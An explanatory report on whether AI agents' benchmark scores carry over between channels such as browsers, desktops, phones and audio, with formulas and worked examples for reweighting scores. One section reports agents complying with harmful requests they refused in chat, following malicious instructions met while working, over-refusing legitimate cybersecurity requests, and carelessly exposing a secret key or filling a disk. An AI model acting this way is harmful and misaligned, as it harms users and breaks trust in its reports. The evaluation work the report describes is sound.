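Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the published scores. Models don't all need to take the same tests. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B link the two models. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying approach and uses it to forecast capabilities and detect sudden accelerations.

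A general score can't replace a first measurement in a new channel, because the formula needs the benchmark's difficulty, which nobody can estimate until some models have been tested on it. Suppose a model has an ECI of 160 and a new iPhone benchmark has a slope of 0.1. The formula predicts a score of 73% if the benchmark's difficulty is 150 but only 27% if it is 170, although the index would rank models in the same order in both cases.

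### Which channels the index includes

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, used to score 264 models. The list doesn't include GAIA, AgentBench or API-Bank. Epoch AI doesn't label the benchmarks by channel, so the table below groups examples by what each test is known to involve.

| Channel | Examples in the index |
|---|---|
| Desktop screen | OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0 |
| Workplace websites, chat and files | The Agent Company |
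| Command line and code | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified |
| Images | VPCT (predicting motion from a picture), GeoBench (locating photographs) |
| Android, iOS, audio, video | None recognisable |

Most of the other benchmarks are text tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths or programming. A model needs only four usable scores to get an ECI, and all four could come from text tests. Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across the available settings. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it may overstate the ability of a product that runs on a cheaper setting.

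The index is therefore good evidence that ability carries over among text, code and, to some extent, desktop tasks. Applying it to phone and audio tasks is an extrapolation. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so an excellent speech model could get a mediocre score.

### What the common factor leaves unexplained

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation that a single scale misses. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains.

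The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark shown contributed to it positively. That is the general factor. Most of what remained looked like noise, except for a second component of borderline significance. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---:|
| The Agent Company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse (desktop use) | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | +0.33 |
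| VideoMME (questions about videos) | −0.35 |
| VPCT | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |

Relative to their general ability, models that were unusually good at operating computers tended to be unusually weak on video, visual puzzles and very hard maths. The component that captures this pattern is called "Claudiness" because five Claude models were at one end and five OpenAI models at the other. OSWorld involves looking at screenshots, yet it falls on the opposite side from the video and visual puzzle tests. Finding a button on a screen and understanding a film are evidently too different for one "vision" score to represent both.

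This suggests that ability in one channel doesn't fully carry over to another. The analysis had to fill in missing scores from similar models, however, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. The number of factors also depends on which tests are included, and the analysis can't find an ability that none of its tests measure. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one 2023 study that found three factors in language models' abilities with another that found only one.

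Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. The difference matters for an untested channel because in the contingent world a model improves only in the areas its developer has worked on. Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. If that explanation is right, assumptions about channels with few benchmarks are the riskiest, because developers have less reason to work on those channels and fewer ways to notice problems.

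### How far computer use lagged behind software

Even if models ranked in the same order on software and desktop work, the top model could succeed far more often at one than the other. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has compared absolute levels of ability using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

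METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks without running new tests on most of them. It used a formula much like Epoch AI's, with task length in place of difficulty:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how much harder longer tasks are. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks. With that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

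In software, maths and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Their computer-use horizons, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. With a horizon 50 times shorter and a β of 0.6, a model that completed half of 100-minute software tasks would complete only about 3% of computer-use tasks of that length. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter corresponds to a score about 27 to 33 points lower, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

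The size of the lag is uncertain. METR had no results for individual OSWorld tasks, so it couldn't check whether longer tasks are harder by the amount it assumed. OSWorld's short tasks also cover a narrow range of lengths, and its faulty tasks would have lowered the estimate.

The cause is also uncertain, though poor visual perception can't be the whole explanation. METR cites OSWorld's developers, who found that 75% of the failures they examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But the WebArena agents lagged about as far behind, even though they received the page's underlying text structure and not just a picture of it.

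Video doesn't fit this scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Accuracy fell by only about 14 points although the videos were at least 15 times as long, perhaps because a question about an hour of film can depend on just a few moments. A "one-hour horizon" for video would therefore not be comparable to a one-hour horizon for software.

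### Whether the lag has shrunk

The 40- to 100-fold figure is still cited. METR (2026) repeated it in January and named poor perception as one cause, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) repeated it in November. Both rely on the 2025 estimate, which describes models that are now very old.

A rough calculation with METR's formula suggests that the time horizon of desktop agents has grown 20- to 37-fold in under two years. In March 2025, computer use lagged 50 times behind a software horizon of 100 minutes, which implied a horizon of about two minutes. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took people the median time of 1.6 hours, Claude Opus 5's two full-completion scores, 31.43% and 44.33%, would imply horizons of about 39 and 74 minutes.

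But horizons on METR's mainly software tasks also grew, by about sixfold in nine months, according to its January post. At that pace, software horizons would have grown more than desktop horizons over the same period, so there is no good reason to think the lag has closed, and it may have widened. The calculation is crude because it uses a slope from software and compares two very different desktop benchmarks. Software horizons are imprecise too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

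A better update would measure how success depends on task length within the desktop. *OSWorld 2.0* made a start by comparing the average partial score of five models on each task with the time the task takes people. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents (an average score below 0.3), which fits the time-horizon view. But of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents, and 44.4% were still hard. Some of these short tasks require quick reactions or checking an edited image by eye. Human time therefore predicts an agent's difficulty fairly well on long office jobs but poorly on short jobs that depend on seeing and timing. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends measured on software transfer only partially to general computer use.

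### Whether agents learn the task or the interface

Developers often train agents to imitate a stronger model's actions in recorded runs of the tasks. The agent may learn what each tool does, which should help it elsewhere, or it may just learn which commands usually follow which screens. Either raises its score on the original benchmark.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, separated the two by renaming the commands. One version used synonyms (`search` might become `find`, for example), and the other used meaningless names. The tasks, the commands' effects and their written descriptions stayed the same, so an agent that read the descriptions could still use the commands. The tests covered 16 environments from AgentBench and a similar collection, AgentGym.

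On AgentBench's Web Shopping, AgentLM-14B outscored GPT-3.5 only when the original names were kept. AgentLM-14B, which was trained on recorded AgentBench runs, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless names. GPT-3.5, which the researchers had not trained this way, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5.

Those are different models, so they may differ in other ways. For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues tested the same models before and after training. The table shows their scores on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores that AgentBench also uses.

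| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma3-4B, before training | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, after | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma3-12B, before | 22.5 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, after | 46.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |

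Training raised all four models' scores on the original interface. When the commands were replaced with synonyms, the Gemma models kept some of the gain, but the Qwen models did worse than before training. When the commands were given meaningless names, all four models did worse than before training. In some failed runs, the trained agents kept trying to use the old commands, which helps explain the lower scores.

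Renaming made little difference in some environments. AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-14B handled AgentBench's database tasks about as well afterward, although the larger AgentLM-70B fell from 42.0 to 2.0 with synonyms. Renaming can also hurt a model without this training. GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 on Web Shopping with meaningless names, so that version of the task may have been harder for some other reason. Gu and colleagues suggest that simpler training examples, each focused on one tool, might help agents learn what the tools do.

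These experiments show that a large gain on one interface can disappear on another that differs only in its vocabulary. Moving from Android to iOS changes much more than vocabulary, but the experiments used text commands and mostly small models, so they don't show that a leading model trained on Android would fail on an iPhone. Renaming the tools is also an easy test for anyone who runs a benchmark based on functions, and a steep drop in the score is a good reason to doubt that the original score will carry over.

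### Three causes of a low score in a new channel

If an agent completes 80% of its tasks in a browser but 30% in a new channel, the model may be unable to perceive the new kind of input, or the scaffold may lack a tool that the tasks require. Or the new tasks may be harder, in which case the agent might have completed only 30% of equally hard browser tasks. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and a tester can check for each by changing one thing at a time.

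| Possible cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't perceive the input | Supply a careful text version of the same content | The score rises |
| The scaffold lacks a tool | Add the tool and rerun the same model | The score rises |
| The tasks are harder | Run matched tasks in both channels | The gap shrinks |

Matched tasks, which differ only in channel, are the hardest to arrange. The text and voice versions of the customer-service tasks nearly match, as do iOSWorld's two settings, but in each case something besides the channel changed.

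OpenHands-Versa, the agent introduced in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, shows how much an agent's abilities can depend on its scaffold. Its developers started with OpenHands, a software engineering agent that could run commands and edit code. The OpenHands browser gave the model only the text of the accessibility tree, and its file viewer opened only plain text. OpenHands also had no search function, and CAPTCHAs often blocked it when it used a search engine through the browser.

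Claude 3.7 Sonnet could process images, but OpenHands did not send it the picture when a task involved a chart on a web page, so a low score would have looked like poor vision. The developers added screenshots with numbered elements, a search service that doesn't go through a browser, and converters for PDFs, slides and other files. They also added a regular prompt for the agent to review its progress and plan its next steps.

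With Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands-Versa answered 51.16% of GAIA's test questions, fixed 34.43% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Multimodal, and fully completed 33.14% of the tasks in The Agent Company, a simulated workplace. The developers report that it matched or beat the best earlier reproducible agents on all three. They also found that, when both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it browsed and accessed information better than ordinary OpenHands, with no loss of coding ability. Since they made several changes together, the comparison can't show which tool helped most.

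Many of the specialised agents examined could not have taken all three tests. SWE-Agent, built for software repairs, had no browser. Several systems built for GAIA could run Python programs but couldn't edit existing files, which makes repairing software very awkward. A low score outside an agent's speciality would reflect its tools much more than the ability of its language model.

A tool can affect an agent's score even if it adds no new actions. In *OSWorld 2.0*'s tests, Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% of tasks when it could send only one action at a time and 18.2% when it could send several together. Opus 4.8 rose from 18.5% to 20.6%. The gains were about five tasks for Opus 4.7 and two for Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8's gain could easily be chance.

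The same causes can make a benchmark overstate ability. The test's scaffold may have better tools than the product will have, the agent may have been trained to use the benchmark's own commands, and shortcuts in the tasks can hide weak perception. The errors can also cancel out. An agent might lose points for lacking a PDF reader and gain as many from memorised answers, so that its score looks believable and reveals neither problem.

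As with captions, a company should test the agent with the scaffold its product will use. If the product has no PDF reader, the low score is the relevant one. A researcher who wants to know what the model can do should add the reader and test again.

### Whether safe behaviour in chat holds on other platforms

Safety test results also might not carry over from one channel to another. Many safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests in a chat window. The same model might behave differently as an agent that can carry out the request, for example by sending an email.

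In tests with BrowserART, a 2024 set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, models that refused harmful instructions as chatbots often didn't refuse them as agents. One likely reason is that a harmful chat answer is visibly harmful text, whereas an agent acts through ordinary clicks and keystrokes that each look harmless.

OS-Harm, from 2025, tests desktop agents on 150 tasks in the OSWorld environment. It covers harmful requests from the user, malicious instructions the agent comes across while working, and harmful mistakes the agent makes by itself. The models tested, including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all complied with many harmful requests. They were also fairly vulnerable to malicious instructions, and occasionally did something unsafe without being told to.

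MobileSafetyBench runs on emulated Android phones and includes messaging and banking apps. Agents based on the leading models of 2024 often failed to prevent harm. Telling them to put safety first helped, but they still needed much improvement.

Developers have since replaced all of the models tested, so these failure rates can't be applied to current agents. The results are still good evidence that a model's refusal rate in chat may not hold when it operates a device.

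*OSWorld 2.0* provides newer evidence about carelessness, which a chat test can hardly measure. It checked a subset of tasks for harmful side effects. In one, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site and exposed a secret key stored in one of the files. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, filling the disk. A third agent repeatedly forced an office program to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. The agents were doing legitimate work but didn't protect the user while they did it.

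Developers now report some of these results separately. In Anthropic's safety tests for agents, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6, especially at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it works with. On cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, while the model's scores on coding and computer-use safety tests were between those of two other recent models. A model's safety in conversation and as an agent can therefore change by different amounts in the same release.

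Low ability can make an agent look safe. If a phone agent accepts a harmful request but fails because it can't find the right button, a scorer that checks only the outcome may count the run as safe. A later model may find the button and do the harm. A safety test should therefore record refusals, failed attempts and completed harm separately, and include legitimate requests to show whether the agent refuses too often.

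Neither OS-Harm nor MobileSafetyBench can show how an agent behaves on an iPhone or in a phone call. A developer releasing an agent for either would need to give the same model the same requests in chat and in the new setting, with the tools customers will have.

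## Calculating the distortion, choosing benchmarks and reporting results

An agent that does well in some channels and badly in others can get a high or low overall score, depending on how much each channel counts. If a benchmark's mix of tasks differs from the mix people give the agent, the score will overstate or understate how well the agent does for them. The error is easy to calculate once the success rate in each channel is known.

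### The formula

Let b_c be the share of a benchmark's score that comes from channel c, u_c the share of the agent's real tasks in that channel, and s_c its success rate there. Then

benchmark score = Σ b_c × s_c

ability in use = Σ u_c × s_c

distortion = benchmark score − ability in use = Σ (b_c − u_c) × s_c

Statisticians call the second calculation direct standardization. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies it to agent leaderboards.

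Suppose a property-management firm is choosing between two agents. Of the tasks it plans to assign, 40% are on websites, 25% involve files such as leases and spreadsheets, 20% are in phone apps, and 15% involve tenants' voicemails or videos of damage. The firm finds a benchmark with 60% web tasks and 40% file tasks.

| Channel | Share of use | Share of benchmark | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
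| Web | 40% | 60% | 85% | 78% |
| Files | 25% | 40% | 80% | 76% |
| Phone | 20% | 0% | 40% | 65% |
| Audio or video | 15% | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| **Benchmark score** | | | **83.0%** | **77.2%** |
| **Ability in use** | | | **66.5%** | **72.2%** |

For agent A, the benchmark score is 0.60 × 85 + 0.40 × 80 = 83.0. Its ability in use is 0.40 × 85 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.15 × 30 = 66.5. The benchmark overstates A's ability by 16.5 points and B's by 5.0, so a firm that picks the agent with the higher score gets the worse one, even if every success rate in the table is accurate.

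Nearly all of A's distortion comes from the missing channels. A is about equally good at web and file tasks, so keeping the firm's own ratio of the two in the benchmark would have changed its score only from 83.0% to 83.1%. An agent equally good at everything would have no distortion under any mix of tasks.

### Bounds for untested channels

In practice, the firm wouldn't know the phone, audio and video rates, because the benchmark doesn't test them. It would know only that web and file tasks contribute 34 + 20 = 54 points to A's ability in use. The other 35% of the firm's tasks could add 0 to 35 points, so A's ability in use is between 54% and 89%. The same calculation puts B's between 50.2% and 85.2%.

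The width of each range equals the untested share of use. Adding a thousand web tasks would make the web rate more precise, but the range would still be 35 points wide.

These ranges overlap, so the firm can't tell which agent is better for it. A's lead on web and file tasks is worth 3.8 points, so B is better if its average success rate in the untested channels is more than 10.9 points higher than A's (3.8 / 0.35).

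If the firm is confident that A would succeed at between 20% and 80% of the untested tasks, it can narrow the range for A's ability in use to between 61% and 82%. A general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index may help the firm choose those limits, but the result is partly a guess and the firm should label it as one.

Huang calls a comparison "unsupported" when the chosen mix of tasks includes a group that one of the agents never attempted. For example, AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' runs graded by experts, has no runs by Llama 3.3 on VisualWebArena. Huang therefore left that benchmark out and gave equal weight to the other three groups of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 33.9% to 30.0%, and the order of the four agents didn't change. This compares all four agents fairly, but it no longer covers the visual tasks.

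Leaving out the tasks that a model can't attempt can also inflate its score. The formula for overall accuracy in *OmniStepBench* counts only the tasks that apply to a model, so a text-only model skips the 71 multimodal tasks out of 233. The text-only MiMo-V2.5-Pro scores 76.0% on the text tasks, and MiMo-V2.5, which also accepts images, scores 75.5%. Their overall accuracies by that formula would be 76.0% and 71.4%, because only MiMo-V2.5 has to attempt the harder multimodal tasks. If the 71 skipped tasks counted as failures, MiMo-V2.5-Pro would get 52.8%. *OmniStepBench* avoids the problem in its main table by listing text and multimodal results separately.

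### Assumptions, and tasks that need two channels

The formula assumes that an agent succeeds as often on the firm's phone tasks as on the benchmark's. That requires similar apps and difficulty, the same scaffold and a scorer that is usually right. A success rate from AndroidWorld wouldn't justify filling in the phone row for a firm whose staff all have iPhones.

It also assumes that every task belongs to exactly one channel, which is often false. The firm's agent might have to listen to a voicemail about a leak and then book a plumber on a website. If success at the two parts is independent, A completes 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5% of such tasks and B completes 0.60 × 0.78 = 46.8%. If these tasks make up 10% of use, taken equally from the web share and the audio and video share, A's ability in use falls from 66.5% to 63.3% and B's from 72.2% to 70.0%.

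Independence is only a convenient assumption. With the same two rates, A could complete as many as 30% of the combined tasks, if it never failed the web part after understanding the voicemail, or as few as 15%. Multiplying may also count some failures twice, since poor planning has already lowered both rates. But passing information from one part to the next creates new ways to fail, as the multi-device tasks in JarvisGUI suggest.

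Testing combined tasks directly is safer, but few benchmarks have many of them. OS-Omni, by Shen and colleagues, has 300 tasks, of which 12 are workflows that cross devices. If an agent completed six of those 12, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 25% to 75%.

### Why a few tasks aren't coverage

Suppose a benchmark has 165 questions, as GAIA's public set does, and five of them need audio. An agent that can't process sound loses only about 3 percentage points (5/165). Changing the scaffold can move a score by more than that, so nobody would notice the weakness from the overall score. Yet a comparison table could correctly list the benchmark as testing audio.

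Looking at the five questions separately doesn't help much because the sample is so small. An agent that answers three of them correctly has an observed success rate of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 88%. For an agent that fails all five, the interval still reaches 43%. These intervals use the Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the usual plus-or-minus formula.

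| Tasks | Successes | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

The number of tasks a benchmark needs depends on the size of the gap it has to detect. Agents A and B are 25 points apart on phone tasks, a gap that exceeds the margin of error with about 30 tasks per agent. They are only seven points apart on web tasks, and a gap that small requires about 235 tasks per agent. Fewer are usually needed if both agents attempt the same tasks. A small set of tasks can therefore reveal a serious weakness in a new channel, but it can't rank two agents of similar ability.

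Even benchmarks with hundreds of tasks often fail to show which of the leading entries is best. Huang recalculated the scores of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from 12 code repositories, giving each repository equal weight. One entry using Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, which put it behind one using Doubao-Seed-Code that fell from 78.8% to 78.0%. But the uncertainty interval for each adjusted score is about 15 points wide, so neither order is well established. Huang ranks one entry above another only if the gap is at least two points and has statistical support, and 39 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten did not meet that standard.

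Those intervals are wide partly because a repository with few tasks now counts as much as one with many. Intervals also widen when a firm gives 15% of the weight to a channel in which it has five tasks.

### Where the shares of use come from

A company that already runs an agent can sample the requests people gave it and classify them by channel. If 30 of 200 requests involve audio or video, the share is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. That is usually precise enough. The larger problem is that people don't ask for things they know the agent can't do. If the agent can't open recordings, its logs will contain hardly any voicemail tasks, however many voicemails the staff handle. Staff could fill this gap by keeping a diary of their own work for a week or two.

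A company without an agent has to rely on public data, none of which was designed for this purpose. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses 3,797,117 agent skill files, which are written instructions for particular jobs, from public GitHub repositories. It compares them with the work tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The files show what people have prepared agents to do, but not how often the agents do it. They came from 195,841 accounts, an average of 19 files each. People who publish on GitHub probably give their agents more programming work than most people would.

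O\*NET can also be the starting point. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) filtered O\*NET's 18,796 task descriptions down to 2,131 that are done on a computer, then designed test tasks for the skills that many occupations share. It measures coverage by the share of employment its tasks represent. This is a good model for choosing tasks, but someone still has to code the channel, because a description such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" doesn't show whether an accountant does it in a browser, in a desktop program or on a phone.

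The firm must also decide whether to measure shares by number of tasks, time or something else. Suppose it has ten phone tasks that take a minute each and one lease review that takes three hours. The phone tasks are 91% of the total by number but about 5% by time. If an agent can make payments, the cost of a failure may matter more than either. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a plain average over scenarios rarely matches how people use a model, and recommends weighting scenarios by both use and stakes.

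The exact shares often don't matter. In the property firm's case, B is the better agent as long as phone, audio and video tasks make up more than about 18% of use, assuming the proportions within each group stay the same. The firm's estimate is 35%, so it could be well off without changing the decision. Huang proposes the more cautious check of finding the smallest change in the mix that would reverse the ranking. In this case, that change would move about 15.5 percentage points of use to the web, removing all of the audio and video tasks and a few of the phone tasks.

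The scores are much closer in a real example from *OmniStepBench*. GPT-6.1 Sol leads GPT-6 Astra by 81.2% to 80.3% on text tasks but trails it by 75.7% to 78.0% on multimodal ones. GPT-6 Astra therefore scores higher overall if more than 28% of a user's tasks are multimodal. In the benchmark itself, 30% of tasks are multimodal, so the two models are almost level overall. But each gap amounts to less than two tasks, which is too small to justify choosing either model. Cost is a much better basis for choosing, since GPT-6 Astra costs about six times as much per task.

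### Benchmarks compared with jobs and apps

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks (72,342 tasks) with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. GPT-5 matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to the job fields and skills in O\*NET. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

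Most benchmark tasks belong to computing and mathematics, a field with only 7.6% of US employment. Very few benchmark tasks cover some other fields where the work is mostly digital.

| Field | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Many tasks involve "getting information" or "working with computers", which account for an estimated 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, while few involve interacting with other people. Wang and colleagues calculated those percentages by weighting each occupation by the skill's importance to it, so they are not the share of workers who use each skill.

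Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have favoured work that is convenient to specify and check. That is very plausible, but programmers probably use agents far more than lawyers or managers do, so the emphasis on programming may fit today's agent use better than it fits the labour market. The labour market is the better comparison for a company that wants to know whether agents could take on new kinds of work.

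The measure of coverage is also lenient. A field counts as covered if a single task in the sample belongs to it, which is the same problem as with the five audio questions. On this measure, GAIA and GDPval, a set of professional assignments, tie for the highest coverage of job fields, at 47.8%. But GAIA covers only 26.8% of skills, compared with 58.5% for GDPval. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of fields and 85.4% of skills.

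A benchmark can cover many occupations and still miss most channels. Of the 43 benchmarks, SPA-Bench appears to be the only one in which the agent operates a phone's screen, and none tests spoken conversation. The shortage of tasks involving other people may be related, since much of the work people do together happens in calls and meetings.

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) starts from apps instead of occupations. It uses app stores, product documents and industry classifications to list 90 broad domains and 354 narrower ones, divided into consumer, business and employee settings. The list is a useful checklist of what an agent might have to do, but an app store shows which apps exist, not how much people use them.

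*OmniaBench* takes some of its domains from phone apps, but the agent works through function calls rather than a phone interface. Some of these functions handle files and run Python. Grouped by platform, the benchmark belongs with API-Bank and AppWorld. It also covers each domain thinly. Of the 644 tasks in the main test set, 354 come from a rule that selects one task for every narrow domain, so a score for any single domain would mean almost nothing.

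The three settings have enough tasks to compare, and the order of the models changes between them.

| Model | Consumer (215 tasks) | Business (323) | Employee (106) | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.5% | 60.7% | 48.1% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.1% | 57.6% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55.8% | 57.3% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.0% | 58.2% | 58.5% | 56.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 ranks first overall but last of these four on employee tasks, which make up only a sixth of the total. A company that wants an agent for its own staff might therefore prefer GPT-5.5, the lowest of the four overall. It would be better to run more tasks before deciding, because the 10-point gap on employee tasks is based on 11 tasks and is within the margin of error.

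### What two well-known leaderboards include

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard from Princeton University and the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis both combine several benchmarks, and buyers may treat either as a general measure of agents. The table sorts their components by channel. The percentages are the weights Artificial Analysis reports for version 5.0.1 of its index.

| Channel | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Intelligence Index |
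|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Online-Mind2Web, AssistantBench, GAIA | No browsing test |
| Documents and other files | Some GAIA questions | AA-Briefcase (15%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
| Code and command line | Five coding and science benchmarks | Three coding and science benchmarks (40%) |
| Functions | TAU-bench Airline | AutomationBench-AA (5%) |
| Desktop screen, Android, iOS | Absent | Absent |
| Images | Some GAIA questions; screenshots in some scaffolds | Some questions and document pages |
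| Audio and video | Some GAIA questions | Absent |
| Questions to answer, with no system to operate | None | Three benchmarks (35%) |

Neither leaderboard shows whether an agent can use a phone or a desktop program by looking at the screen. Artificial Analysis describes its index as "primarily text-based" and reports visual reasoning, speech and languages other than English separately. In AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, the source files include interview transcripts, and the agent works by running code in a sandbox with no internet access. A good score is strong evidence that an agent can handle business documents, but not that it can use a browser.

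The index also shows why b_c has to be the share of the score, not of the tasks. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks and AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, but each counts for 15% of the score. The formula fits the index only roughly, because the AA-Briefcase component is a rating based on comparisons between models, not a success rate.

The mix also changes over time. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 in September, it added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy. This kept the index useful for telling new models apart, but the same model can score differently on different versions, so an index score should be reported with its version number.

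The Princeton leaderboard gives a separate result for each benchmark instead of one total, so readers can apply their own weights. Its results are ageing, and the top entries are models from 2025. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, the team has paused adding new models to concentrate on reliability.

### One broad benchmark or several narrow ones

OS-Omni is a broad benchmark with 48 tasks each for Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. One team built all the tasks to be run in the same way, so a lower score on iOS than on Android is less likely to come from a different scorer or step limit than if the two scores came from separate benchmarks.

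This breadth makes each platform's results less precise. An agent that completes 24 of the 48 iOS tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64% for its success rate. The overall score weights all platforms equally, which matches hardly anyone's actual use, but anyone with the separate results can reweight them.

Narrow benchmarks usually have more tasks per channel and test each channel in more depth, but their results are harder to combine. If an agent scores 70% on an Android benchmark and 50% on an iPhone benchmark, the iPhone tasks may simply have been harder. Comparing two agents on the same benchmark is still fair, and that is the comparison that matters when choosing between them.

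Running several benchmarks also takes more work. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week, but takes hours with the common software they built for the nine benchmarks on their leaderboard. Using the same scaffold across benchmarks can lower scores, however. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, their general-purpose scaffold did worse than the specialised one in 11 of 12 comparisons.

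The cost of the runs themselves varies enormously:

- Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. An evaluation on ScienceAgentBench cost an average of $13, and one on Online-Mind2Web cost over $450. They didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.
- At the prices in *OmniStepBench*, all 233 tasks would cost about $23 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $145 with GPT-6 Astra.
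- Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a cost of $17.79 per task for that model on AA-Briefcase at maximum effort. At that price, 91 tasks would cost about $1,600.

Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one scaffold scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another scored 40.0% for $1,577.

It makes sense for most buyers to run a broad benchmark first, or collect its published results by channel, and then spend the rest of the budget on narrow tests of the channels that matter most to them. A broad benchmark with 48 tasks per platform is enough to show that an agent can hardly use an iPhone, but not to choose between two agents that can both use one.

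### A procedure for choosing benchmarks

1. **Estimate the task mix.** Take about 200 recent requests or diary entries and code each one by channel. Mark the tasks that need two channels, and include work that people would like to hand over but can't yet.
2. **Map benchmarks to the mix.** Audit the tasks of each candidate benchmark instead of relying on its name or comparison table. Write down what even the closest match leaves out.
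3. **Fill the largest gap first.** The largest gap is the untested channel with the greatest share of use. If testing it would be very expensive, compare the share of use that each test would cover per dollar.
4. **Run input-removal tests** on tasks with images, sound or video, and don't count a task towards a channel if the agent can pass it without that input.
5. **Test every agent on the same tasks,** with the scaffold that the product will use and the same limits on steps, time and attempts.
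6. **Recalculate ability in use** with the estimated mix and with a few other plausible ones.

For the property firm, the second step might produce this table:

| Tasks | Share of use | Closest benchmarks | Still untested |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Websites | 40% | WebArena, Online-Mind2Web | Logins and payments on live sites |
| Leases and spreadsheets | 25% | OSWorld 2.0 | Microsoft Office on Windows |
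| Phone apps | 20% | MobileWorld or iOSWorld, depending on the staff's phones | The apps that the firm actually uses |
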